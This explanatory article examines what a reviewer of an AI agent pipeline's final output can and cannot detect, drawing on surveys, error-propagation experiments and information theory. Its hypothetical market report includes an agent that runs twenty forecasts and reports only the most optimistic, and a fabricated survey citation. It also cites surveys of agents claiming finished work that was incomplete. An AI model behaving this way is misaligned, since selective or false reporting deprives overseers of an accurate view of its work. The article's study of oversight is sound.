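# What human review of the final output can and cannot catch in multi-step AI agent work

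## What a reviewer at the end of an agent pipeline sees

In a final review, a person checks a finished piece of work before anyone relies on it. Editors and auditors have long done this for other people's work, and many people now do it for AI agents, which may search, calculate and write for minutes or hours before delivering a document, a spreadsheet or a change to a program. The reviewer usually did not follow the work as it happened. Whether that matters depends on what went wrong and what traces of it remain.

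There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, calling other software or sending messages to other agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) also requires that the system plan its own way to the user's goal. A program that only completes the line of code someone is typing does not count as an agent.

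### A market report with five errors

Suppose a maker of electric cargo bikes is considering whether to open a warehouse to serve four European countries. A manager types a request of a few lines, and four agents work on it in turn. The search agent looks for sources and saves the ones that seem relevant. The extraction agent copies sales and price figures from the saved files into a spreadsheet. The analysis agent forecasts demand from the spreadsheet. The writing agent uses their work to write a twelve-page report, with a reference list, that recommends opening the warehouse. The manager must approve the report or send it back.

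This is a *pipeline*, a task done in a sequence of steps by one or more agents, where each step uses what earlier steps produced. A *handoff* is the point where one step's output becomes the next step's input, and the example has three. The twelve pages are the *final artifact*. The *trace* is the record of the run, with its messages, tool calls, intermediate files and any reasoning the agents wrote down. It is stored on a server, if the company kept it. Final review in the strict sense means checking the final artifact without the trace, as the manager does by reading only the twelve pages.

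The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a research product in which a lead agent plans the work and starts several search agents in parallel, with a separate agent for citations. Anthropic's own description, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, says the search agents condense what they find before passing it to the lead agent. The lead agent therefore works from summaries of the sources.

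The market report that reaches the manager has five problems. A table on page 3 lists last year's sales in the four countries as 41,000, 28,000, 17,000 and 9,000 bikes and gives the total as 105,000, but the numbers add up to 95,000. On page 5, a claim about dealers' margins cites a trade association's survey, with a title and a page number, but the writing agent made the survey up. Page 6 gives the average selling price as €4,900 instead of €4,300 because the extraction agent took the number from the wrong row of a real industry yearbook.

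The search agent also never retrieved a government notice announcing that the largest of the four countries will end its purchase subsidy for cargo bikes next spring, and the market report doesn't mention the change. This is an *omission*, something that should be in the final artifact but is not. Finally, the forecast on page 9 is for growth of 14% a year. The analysis agent tried twenty versions of that forecast, with different starting years and price assumptions. Nineteen came out between 1% and 6%, and the agent reported only the twentieth, whose arithmetic is correct.

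For each of these errors the manager has something different to go on.

| Error | Where it arose | What the manager has in hand | What lies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 105,000 | Writing | The four sales figures and the total, in one table | The spreadsheet behind the table |
| Invented survey | Writing | A sentence about margins and a complete-looking reference | The association's real list of publications |
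| Price of €4,900 | Extraction | One number and a reference to a real yearbook | The yearbook, and the extraction agent's copy of the row |
| Missing subsidy notice | Search | A list of the sources that the search agent did save | The notice itself, and the search terms the agent tried |
| Growth of 14% | Analysis | A chart, a growth rate and a paragraph on method, all for one forecast | The nineteen other forecasts |

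Apart from what the agents supplied, the manager knows the bicycle trade, remembers what the request was for, and has perhaps half an hour to review the output.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that in programming, too, an agent's commands and file reads may never show in the code it delivers, even though a command can delete data and a file read can expose a password. Faults like the planted ones are also common. Of the 203 developers they surveyed, 39% often got plausible but incorrect output, and 41% often had an agent say a job was complete when parts were missing or broken.

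The missing record often exists somewhere. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of about 1,300 professionals from late 2025, 62% said their organisation could inspect an agent's individual steps and tool calls. LangChain sells tools for doing this, and most of its respondents work in technology, so the share may be lower elsewhere. Even when engineers keep a trace for debugging, a manager reviewing the output does not have it at hand. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did.

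### How common final review is

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest survey of agents in regular use. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses from people who build agents, all gathered between April and November 2025. Of those responses, 86 were about systems in production or on trial with users. The paper reports that 74% of these systems depend primarily on human evaluation, but only 31 respondents answered that question, so the figure represents about 23 systems, not 64. Respondents selected the methods that gave them confidence in their system's output, and the human category included crowd workers' ratings and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as well as expert review. The question also didn't separate checks during development from checks on live work. Human review was also common in LangChain's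 larger sample, where 59.8% of organisations that evaluate their agents used it.

In the interviews, teams described people as the final verifiers of what agents produce: the agent suggests, and an expert approves. One system prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, always looking up coverage first, then reviewing medical necessity, then searching for risks. Fifteen of the 20 systems could run without anyone waiting for them, a few in hourly or overnight batches, and in such cases the reviewer naturally sees the work when it is finished. Some teams had a second model grade the outputs, and experts reviewed only the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest.

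Builders of 60 systems reported how many steps their system ran before a person had to step in, and 68% of those systems ran at most ten. Some of those interventions would be *checkpoints*, which are checks at a handoff before the next step starts. A person who makes these checks knows more than the manager in the example. So the survey is good evidence that people check what agents produce, but weaker evidence that they check only at the end.

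In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues asked 17 experienced developers how they oversaw coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the output afterwards, and they discussed the reviewing most. They rarely watched an agent at work. One said of the agent's thinking: "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. All tended to split their work into small tasks, and the researchers suspect this is why watching seemed unnecessary. A reviewer who has just planned one small task with an agent and delegated it has a good deal of context, but someone who receives the result of a long pipeline may have almost none.

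In a survey that Wu, Wermke and colleagues ran in August and September 2026, 57% of developers said that they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. By contrast, the developers interviewed a year earlier rarely monitored anything. Part of the difference may be due to method, since it is easier to tick "I watch and intervene" in a questionnaire than to describe to an interviewer how one does it. But habits may have changed too, and usage logs give some reason to think that developers can watch agents more as they come to trust them more. Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of uninterrupted agent work) to around 9%. The logs don't show how carefully anyone read the result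 later.

When developers are careful, they check the product more closely than the actions that led to it. In the 2026 survey, 52% carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a privileged command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. The share was 67% among developers who reviewed code less carefully, but the difference was not significant. Of all respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce.

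One response is to have other agents review the work first. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who delegated review to agents more than any other supervisory task, and looked at the work themselves only after several rounds of agent review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human review at those companies has fallen to less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. People there mostly see what AI monitors have flagged.

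Nearly all the close observation of reviewers has been of programmers, who can run tests and use a tool that displays every changed line. Managers who approve market reports have been observed much less. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a catalogue of 30 agent products, reports that browser agents, which carry out tasks on websites, run with limited intervention once started. Their users presumably also have only the outcome to review.

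### What approval is supposed to settle

When the manager signs off on the market report, the approval could mean that the result is right, that the agents produced it properly, or that the same pipeline can be trusted with the next report. People confuse these three claims, but a reviewer may have good grounds for one and none for another.

Whether the result is right depends on what the report says and how that compares with the facts. The sales figures must add up, the survey it cites must exist, and the price must be correct. The report must also be the one the manager wanted, which agents don't always produce. In the 2026 survey, 65% of the developers had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction.

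A *process error* is a fault in how the work was done, whether or not the result is wrong. Suppose demand for cargo bikes does grow by 14% a year. The forecast was then right, but picking the most optimistic of twenty was still a process error, because the manager opened a warehouse on evidence that pointed the other way. Conversely, four agents could do everything correctly and the forecast could still fail because a competitor halves its prices. Anyone who judged the two pipelines by their outcomes would keep the one with the process error.

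The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues reviewed an agent's work afterwards to make sure that the output was correct and that the agent had reached it by an appropriate approach. But several of them judged the approach by the agent's plan, which they treated as a faithful account of what the agent then did, even though a plan is written before the work. The analysis agent's plan might have read "forecast demand from past sales", which would have been true of all twenty attempts.

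The last matter is whether the pipeline would work again. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reviewing a completed run, to understand and validate it, from looking ahead to related tasks that could reuse the process. Engineers call the ability to keep working reliability, which Pan and colleagues, following an older engineering standard, define as the probability of running without failure for a specified period in a specified environment.

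A reviewer can learn very little from a single report about how often a pipeline fails. If the cargo-bike pipeline produced a seriously wrong report once in every five runs, the manager would still have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting four good ones in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of one in twenty with 95% confidence would take 59 good reports in a row, or almost fifteen years of quarterly reports. This calculation also assumes that the manager recognises every bad report and that the pipeline stays the same throughout. The pipeline may change, since models get upgraded. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break a working workflow.

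## How errors change as they pass from one agent to the next

The price of €4,900 in the market report began as one wrong cell in a spreadsheet. Anyone who compared it with the yearbook would have seen the mistake within a minute. Two more agents then worked from the spreadsheet. The writing agent copied the price onto page 6. The analysis agent may also have used it, for instance to estimate revenue, and that estimate would be wrong even though 4,900 appeared nowhere in it.

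What a reviewer can find depends partly on what later agents do with an error. They may copy it, calculate from it, put it into words, drop a warning that came with it, make it worse, or correct it.

### Copying and rewriting

An error that agents copy unchanged is the easiest to trace, because a reviewer can still look up the wrong number. But agents often rewrite whole documents, and a rewrite can introduce errors into parts that were correct.

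*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage with edits that can be undone. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then in a new session merges them back into one ledger in date order. If it does both jobs perfectly, the final ledger matches the original. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, or twenty edits, using real documents from 52 fields, and compared the result with the original. The three best of 19 models lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Those three models date from early 2026 or shortly before, and newer ones probably do better, since OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7 to 71.5 points out of 100 in 16 months.

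The damage came mostly from sudden large failures. About 80% of it arose in round trips that each lowered a document's score by at least ten points, and in other rounds the models reproduced the document almost perfectly. About half of the runs with Claude 4.6 Opus had at least one such failure within twenty edits. Early scores were also poor predictors of later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits, but after twenty GPT 5 scored 48 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models handled it without loss.

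Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly changed it. A changed ledger entry is hard for a reviewer to spot because it looks just like the correct entries around it.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes a similar effect in chains of translations. Longer chains distorted a text more, and adding languages or models often increased the distortion. Stricter prompts and a lower temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) reduced the distortion but did not prevent it.

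### Calculations and prose

Suppose the average price of a cargo bike was €4,500 the year before. The correct figure of €4,300 would mean that prices fell by 4.4%, but with €4,900 the analysis agent would report that they rose by 8.9%. A reader couldn't tell from that percentage that the error came from a row in a yearbook. To find the mistake, the manager would have to know which two prices the agent compared and check both.

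The writing agent might turn this into "strong demand is allowing manufacturers to charge more", leaving no number to check. A manager who knows the trade may find the sentence odd, but could probably also think of reasons it might be true.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) illustrates the same process with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the first of four agents passes on $71.2 billion. The second agent calculates an 8.3% rise from that figure. The third writes of "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The fourth reviews the text without any source documents, so it can only check whether the text is internally consistent, and it approves the analysis. The report contains an explanation that no agent had evidence for. In this case the wrong figure is still in the text, so a reader with Boeing's accounts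 could catch it.

### Lost qualifiers

A handoff can also create an error even when every number is right. The extraction agent might note that a sales figure covers only dealers in the trade association. If the writing agent leaves out that note, the market report presents the figure as covering all dealers.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked whether 4,900 AI summaries of papers from leading science and medical journals broadened the papers' conclusions. They counted a conclusion as broadened if the summary turned a result about the people studied into a claim about a whole group, changed a past-tense result to the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude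 models did so least often, in at most 20% of cases.

Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number of summaries with broad conclusions rose to 80. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% across the models whose temperature could be adjusted.

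Experts who summarised medical articles for a journal digest did not significantly broaden the conclusions, but AI summaries of the same articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. The measure counts even a change of tense as broadening, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were false. The newest models they tested date from early 2025. However, each summary involved only one step, whereas a pipeline may summarise its material several times.

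Instructions can weaken in the same way. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens when one agent reports that work must stop, for example because an approval is missing. When the next agent received the restriction directly, it remained intact in all 120 cases. When the handoff mentioned a plan or deadline first, a model acting as auditor classified the restriction as partly lost in 28.3% of cases. The rate was the same when the handoff left the unresolved approval for someone later in the process.

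Doubt also disappears as work passes between agents. If the extraction agent hesitated between two rows of the yearbook, the spreadsheet shows one price, as if the agent had been certain. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence laundering. The paper mainly argues a position, but in its small experiments every model that received a signal of the earlier doubt became less overconfident.

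*Lost in Communication*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a test in which one agent relayed another's reply. Standard measures of uncertainty for the two agents correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content was held fixed. So if the manager asked the writing agent how sure it was of the price, the answer would be a poor guide to how sure the extraction agent had been of its guess.

### An experiment with 346 planted errors

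Singh and Pawar built a pipeline of four agents to measure how error detection changes along it. A researcher agent takes figures from company filings, an analyst agent calculates changes and ratios, a writer agent produces 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer agent checks that the text is consistent. Each agent sees only the previous agent's output. The pipeline answered 140 financial questions from a benchmark with known correct answers.

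Right after the first agent had finished, a program replaced 346 numbers with wrong ones, two or three per question. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. (The Boeing figure is only 12.8% too high, so it seems to be an illustration and not one of these errors.)

Singh and Pawar then used two methods to look for the planted errors after every step. A model judge, GPT-4o, had no access to sources and read each text as a financial auditor would, flagging suspicious claims. A simple program, the number matcher, compared the numbers in the text with the true values.

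| Text checked | Found by the judge without sources | Found by the matcher with true values | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's prose | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed final text | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The biggest losses came at the first handoff, where the analyst turned figures into calculations. The judge's rate fell by 11.6 points there and the matcher's by 18.8. Turning calculations into prose lowered the rates by another 7 to 8 points. The reviewer agent changed little, which is expected because it edited without the sources.

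In the final text, neither method caught 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%). Singh and Pawar treat these as errors that the pipeline has made invisible, but some may no longer be in the text. The matcher has the true values, so it should flag any wrong number still in the text. When its detection rate falls, many of the planted numbers have probably dropped out. In a later run of the experiment with a different model and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted values remained at the end. A number that drops out may do no harm, or it may leave behind a wrong percentage or conclusion, and the experiment does not distinguish between these outcomes.

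The same doubt applies to the judge. If around a third of the planted numbers were no longer in the text, finding 50.9% of all of them is a fairly good result. The paper also doesn't give the judge's rate of *false alarms*, meaning correct work marked as wrong. That rate matters because a judge that flags almost everything would find many planted errors but be of little use.

When Singh and Pawar gave the first agent's figures to four more models, again without sources, all four missed a larger share of the wrong dollar amounts than of the wrong percentages. The best of them, Qwen3.5-397B, found 85.6% of the wrong dollar amounts and 98.0% of the wrong percentages. Llama 3 70B found 49.3% and 71.4%. This is probably because a large company's costs still look plausible when they are 15% too high, whereas a profit margin that moves from 4% to 14% looks strange.

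Part of the gap may come from how the errors were made, because adding ten points to a small percentage changes it by far more than 40%. Only 49 of the planted errors were percentages, compared with 270 dollar amounts. Still, plausibility clearly matters. The wrong price in the market report is 14% too high, not enough to look absurd. Singh and Pawar did not test errors below 5%, which would presumably be even harder to catch.

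### Does it matter where the check is?

In another experiment, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran it three ways: without any check, with a check of the final text, and with a check at each of the three handoffs. The check was a program that compared numbers with reference values. When it flagged a number at a handoff, the next agent received a note with the correction.

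| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final text | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment does not support that, because the end check only flagged errors in a finished text that no agent then revised. The share of surviving errors could hardly fall, however many the check found.

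The difference of 2.3 points between no check and an end check is probably due to chance, since the average quality score also differed between those two runs (4.16 and 4.44 out of 5) even though the end check did not change the text. A fair comparison would have sent the flagged reports back for correction. Correction might have helped a good deal, because in the first experiment the matcher still found 67.1% of the planted errors in the final text.

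What the experiment does show is that correcting numbers early removes most of the errors. The first check, which compared the researcher agent's figures with the reference values before anyone had calculated from them, caught 75.4%. The second caught 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar multiply the shares that escaped each check to predict how many errors get past all three:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

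By this formula, 10.6% of errors should escape all three checks and about 89% should be caught. But the three checks together caught only 76.9%, barely more than the first check alone. Multiplying works if errors that escape one check are as likely as any others to be caught by the next, and here they were much less likely. The other two checks should have caught 57% of the errors that got past the first, but they caught about 6%.

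One reason may be formatting: if the program cannot match "71200" with "$71.2B" at the first handoff, it will probably fail again at the second. A second check is therefore more useful if it works differently from the first, as a person's review at a checkpoint might.

The measured survival rate of 16.2% looks closer to the formula's 10.6%, but that is partly because some planted numbers drop out of the text without any check catching them.

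Correction also introduced omissions. In 87 of 266 interventions, the agents removed the wrong number without putting in the right one. The quality score fell to 3.93 with checks at every handoff, but it measured only whether the text was consistent with itself, so having the right numbers did not raise it.

Programs did all the error detection in these experiments, and the agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025. The percentages therefore don't indicate how many errors a person would find, or how often a current pipeline would pass them on.

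### When later agents correct errors

Agents in Singh and Pawar's pipeline had little chance to correct a wrong figure, because only the first agent saw the filings. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied chains in which every agent received the original question and all the earlier answers. The questions covered ten subjects the models knew something about, such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire.

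In a study by Jamshidi and colleagues, errors shrank more often than they grew. As claims passed from one agent to the next, the agents corrected 35.2% of them and made 19.4% less wrong. Another 21.3% stayed wrong, and 7.3% got worse. The agents also deleted 11.4% of claims, and in 3.8% of cases they introduced an error into a correct claim or removed it. Over three agents, the average error score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. Factual accuracy, scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

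It is unclear how much of this improvement came from agents correcting each other. The average scores for each model match those for each position in the chain, which means that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs and LLaMA 3 70B always went third. LLaMA may make fewer errors regardless of position. When GPT-5.3 went last in a smaller comparison, its error score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it went first. So reading earlier answers seems to help, but perhaps half as much as the main result suggests.

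Whether later agents can correct an error probably depends on what else they can see. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in six kinds of multi-agent system, including chains, debates and votes. The systems answered questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in material that all the agents shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

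The cargo-bike pipeline is closer to the bad case. Only one agent handled the row from the yearbook, but the later agents had no other source for the price, so none of them could notice that it was wrong.

Yu and colleagues also wanted to predict how far an error would spread without running the whole system each time. They ran the same task with and without a planted error, and had a model score how much each agent's input and output changed. From about 100 such pairs they estimated, for each agent, a matrix *M* that converts a change in its input into a change in its output:

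change in output ≈ *M* × change in input

Each agent has a matrix, whose values are small if the agent rejects a planted error and large if it makes the error worse. A second matrix describes how one agent's output enters the next agent's input. Multiplying the matrices along the connections between agents gives a prediction for the final answer.

The method predicted well which combinations of system and error would react most strongly. Its rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ordering, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler model that went straight from the planted error to the final answer. It predicted the size of the change less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly better than the simpler model's 0.25 to 0.26.

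The ranking was still useful for repairs. Yu and colleagues disabled parts of a system, which lowered its accuracy to about 17%, and then restored the instructions of the one agent their method picked out. Accuracy rose to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%.

Two other methods estimate the risk that a particular answer is wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, combine an agent's own chance of making a mistake, *u*, with the chance *p* that the message it received was wrong and the chance *a* that it accepts a wrong message:

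risk = 1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *a* × *p*)

Suppose the extraction agent gets a price wrong 20% of the time, and the analysis agent makes its own mistakes 10% of the time. If the analysis agent accepts 90% of wrong prices, the risk that its result is wrong is 26%. If it accepts only half of them, the risk is 19%. These estimates can be unreliable because agents report their own acceptance rates, so an agent that overestimates how critically it checks its input will look safer than it is.

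Liu and colleagues tested how well such risk estimates separate wrong answers from right ones in mathematics, medicine and programming. They used AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Adding the risk from earlier agents improved AUROC by 6.1% on average.

In this formula, a correct message can never do harm. But agents sometimes overrule another agent that was right, as the spoiled claims in the experiment by Jamshidi and colleagues show. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates two effects for each message, one if the sender was right and one if it was wrong, and weights them by the sender's estimated risk. This accounts for errors that spread, errors that are corrected and right answers that are lost. In tests with small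 models of up to 4 billion parameters, the method raised AUROC by about 0.05 over the baseline. However, it only works with the trace.

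## When a final artifact still carries evidence of an error

If a reviewer misses an error in a finished report, either the report held no usable sign of it or the reviewer overlooked the sign. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for finding failures in agent runs, points out that a poor score looks the same in both cases. Calculating how often a perfect reviewer would be right about a given kind of artifact can help to tell them apart. If even a perfect reviewer would do little better than guessing, the reviewer needs more information, because taking more care won't help.

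### How well a perfect reviewer could do

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. Depending on how it lands, they hand the reviewer an artifact from a pipeline that worked properly or one from a pipeline with a particular error. The reviewer sees only the artifact and has to decide which pipeline it came from. Guessing would be right half the time. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27* contains a short proof that the best possible accuracy is

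best accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

TV stands for *total variation distance*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here, it is the largest difference the error makes to the probability that an artifact has some feature or combination of features, such as an average price above €4,500. It is 0 if every possible artifact is equally likely with and without the error, and 1 if no artifact could occur in both cases.

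Any reviewer approves some share *a* of the correct artifacts and some share *b* of the faulty ones, and rejects the rest. If correct and faulty artifacts are equally likely, the reviewer is right in ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) of cases, which equals ½ + ½(*a* − *b*). The largest possible value of *a* − *b* is TV, which gives the formula for the best reviewer.

Suppose a pipeline produces a quarterly report of the average number of days customers waited for their bikes. When it works properly, the quarterly averages follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 days and a standard deviation of 3. Then an agent applies a wrong filter that leaves out a fast warehouse, which raises the reported average by 1.5 days. A reviewer who sees only the average can do no better than reject anything above 30.75 days, halfway between the correct and faulty means. About 60% of correct averages fall below that line,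 and so do about 40% of faulty ones. TV is therefore 0.20, and the best accuracy is about 60%.

If the filter raised the average by 9 days, the cut-off would be 34.5 days, and a perfect reviewer would be right about 93% of the time. A reviewer could settle either case by checking the trace. If it shows that 8,200 orders went into the average and the company's order system lists 10,000, something dropped 1,800 orders, even if the average looks normal.

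A pipeline that gets half its reports wrong would be unusually bad. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (Nielsen, 2014) extends the formula to other odds. The table shows the results for the same example with one report in ten faulty.

| | Error of 1.5 days | Error of 9 days |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy if half the reports are faulty | 60% | 93% |
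| Best accuracy if one in ten is faulty | 90% | 97% |
| Faulty reports caught by the most accurate rule, if one in ten is faulty | Almost none | 78% |

The 90% in the middle row is unimpressive because it comes from approving practically everything, which is the most accurate policy when errors are rare and small. Nielsen's version can also give the two kinds of mistake different weights. If missing a faulty report counts as nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best cut-off for the 1.5-day error moves back to 30.75 days. The reviewer then catches 60% of faulty reports but also rejects 40% of correct ones. Because correct reports are much more common, six out of seven rejections are false alarms.

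Evidence can build up over several reports. If the filter is equally likely to be wrong every quarter or right every quarter, a reviewer who averages sixteen quarterly figures could correctly judge which it is 84% of the time. But that takes four years, and it assumes that waiting times don't drift for other reasons.

Real reviewers will usually do worse than these figures, since they rarely know exactly how correct results vary or how much an error would change them. Still, the formula explains why some errors in the market report are much easier to find than others. Correct tables almost never contain a total that differs from the sum of the rows, so TV for the total of 105,000 is close to 1. The price of €4,900 is more like the 1.5-day error, because many correct reports could contain that price.

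### Why later steps cannot restore evidence

The extraction agent's mistake reached the manager by way of the spreadsheet. If the later agents worked only from that spreadsheet, the finished report cannot contain more information about the mistake than the spreadsheet did. This is an example of the *data-processing inequality*. Let *E* be whether the extraction agent made an error, *S* its spreadsheet and *R* the final report. Then

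I(*E*; *R*) ≤ I(*E*; *S*)

Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the inequality to messages between agents. Its proof that a reader with the earlier material can do at least as well as one who sees only the message also applies to reviewers. Anyone with the spreadsheet could run the later steps, produce a report, and judge it as the manager would. A perfect reader of the spreadsheet can therefore always match a perfect reader of the report, and may do better.

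Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science prove a version for comparing two distributions. When both pass through the same later step, they come out no further apart than they went in. The notes use a different measure of distance, but the result also holds for total variation (TV). So the best possible accuracy can stay the same or fall from one handoff to the next.

How far it falls depends on the step. Converting every price from euros to dollars at a stated rate loses no information, because a reader can convert them back, but replacing "prices rose by 8.9%" with "prices rose" discards the size of the increase. The falling detection rates that Singh and Pawar measured along their pipeline fit this pattern. Their number matcher found slightly more errors after the last step than before it, but this doesn't contradict the inequality, which rules out improvement only for the best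 possible reader.

Evidence can disappear even when every message is accurate. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If each reports only its estimated probability of a match, both correctly answer 50% whatever they have seen, so nobody can tell from the reports whether the right connector arrived. In a larger test with 60 combinations of orders and products, pooling such estimates gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the specifications gave 60. Two of the three models estimated their own probabilities exactly, so their errors came from what the messages left out.

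Lost restrictions are especially hard to notice because, as *Facts Without Rules* (2026) points out, the next agent cannot tell that a restriction ever applied. If a dealer shared sales figures on condition that nobody publish them, a report that printed them would look normal.

### Ways round the limit

The inequality applies to reviewers whose only information about an error comes through the pipeline. A manager who opens the yearbook, or who heard from a dealer last week that the subsidy had ended, has information that no handoff could have removed. *PACE* (2026) similarly notes that agents can get around the limit by using external tools.

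Later agents can also go back to the original material. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, using four agents in sequence and 120 arithmetic word problems. They made the first agent pass on a false intermediate step and a wrong answer. When each later agent saw only the previous agent's output, their main model, Qwen3-14B, solved about 21% of the problems. When the three later agents also received the original problem, it solved 60%. When they blanked out the words of the problem, accuracy was only 19%, so the improvement came from the problem's content, not the longer prompt.

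Bu and colleagues also added an agent to inspect the work. On two of the four models, an inspector that couldn't see the problem changed no answers. Across all four, accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector could see the problem. The models were fairly small and had their reasoning mode switched off, so stronger ones might detect more from the text alone.

But agents can recover from an error without finding it. On the same two models, replacing the faulty message with an uninformative line before the later agents received it made no detectable difference, so they had probably solved the problem from scratch. A reviewer who saw the right answer would have had no hint that the first agent had failed.

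Seeing the trace can make a real reader's review worse, though it would never hurt a perfect reviewer, who could always ignore it. Tran and Kiela argue that a model may use a long text so poorly that it would do better with a short, well-chosen message. This rarely happened in their own tests, where a single agent did as well as or better than several agents given the same amount of reasoning, except at the smallest reasoning budget.

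Chu and Shen found a small effect of this kind when a model had to look up one entry in a table of 1,024. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly when given the whole table, and all 25 when another agent sent it only the relevant entry. With eight times as much room for reasoning, it also answered all 25 correctly from the whole table.

Evidence of an error often goes unused even when the record is complete. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, and found that 90% contained evidence against the error, which the agents had not used. Zhao and colleagues tested how well various methods could identify the step that went wrong from the complete traces of 126 failed runs. The best method's first choice was right in 45% of runs, compared with 12% for picking at random. These results come from programs and AI models, and people may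 use a trace differently.

### Masked errors and lost evidence

*Masking* happens when a later step cancels an earlier error, so the result does not show it. *Squeeziness* (Clark and Hierons, 2011) illustrates this with a short program. The correct version adds 2 to a number, while the faulty version multiplies it by 3. If the result is positive, both versions then divide it by 4 and keep the remainder.

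| Input | Correct version | Faulty version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5, remainder 1 | 9, remainder 1 | Right result, error masked |
| 4 | 6, remainder 2 | 12, remainder 0 | Wrong result that looks normal |
| 5 | 7, remainder 3 | 15, remainder 3 | Right result, error masked |
| 6 | 8, remainder 0 | 18, remainder 2 | Wrong result that looks normal |

The two versions agree for every odd number above zero, so a tester who tried only those would never find the fault. For even numbers, the faulty version swaps 0 and 2, which are both ordinary results. If the four remainders are equally common among the inputs, each version produces 0, 1, 2 and 3 a quarter of the time, so TV is zero. Even a perfect reviewer who doesn't know the input can only guess which version produced a result, although half of the faulty version's results are wrong.

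Masking and loss of evidence call for different responses. When an error is masked, a reviewer who accepts the result is right about that result, but the fault remains and may do harm when the inputs change. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) compares such faults to unexploded mines. When the evidence is lost, the harm has already happened, and the reviewer accepts a wrong result because it looks right.

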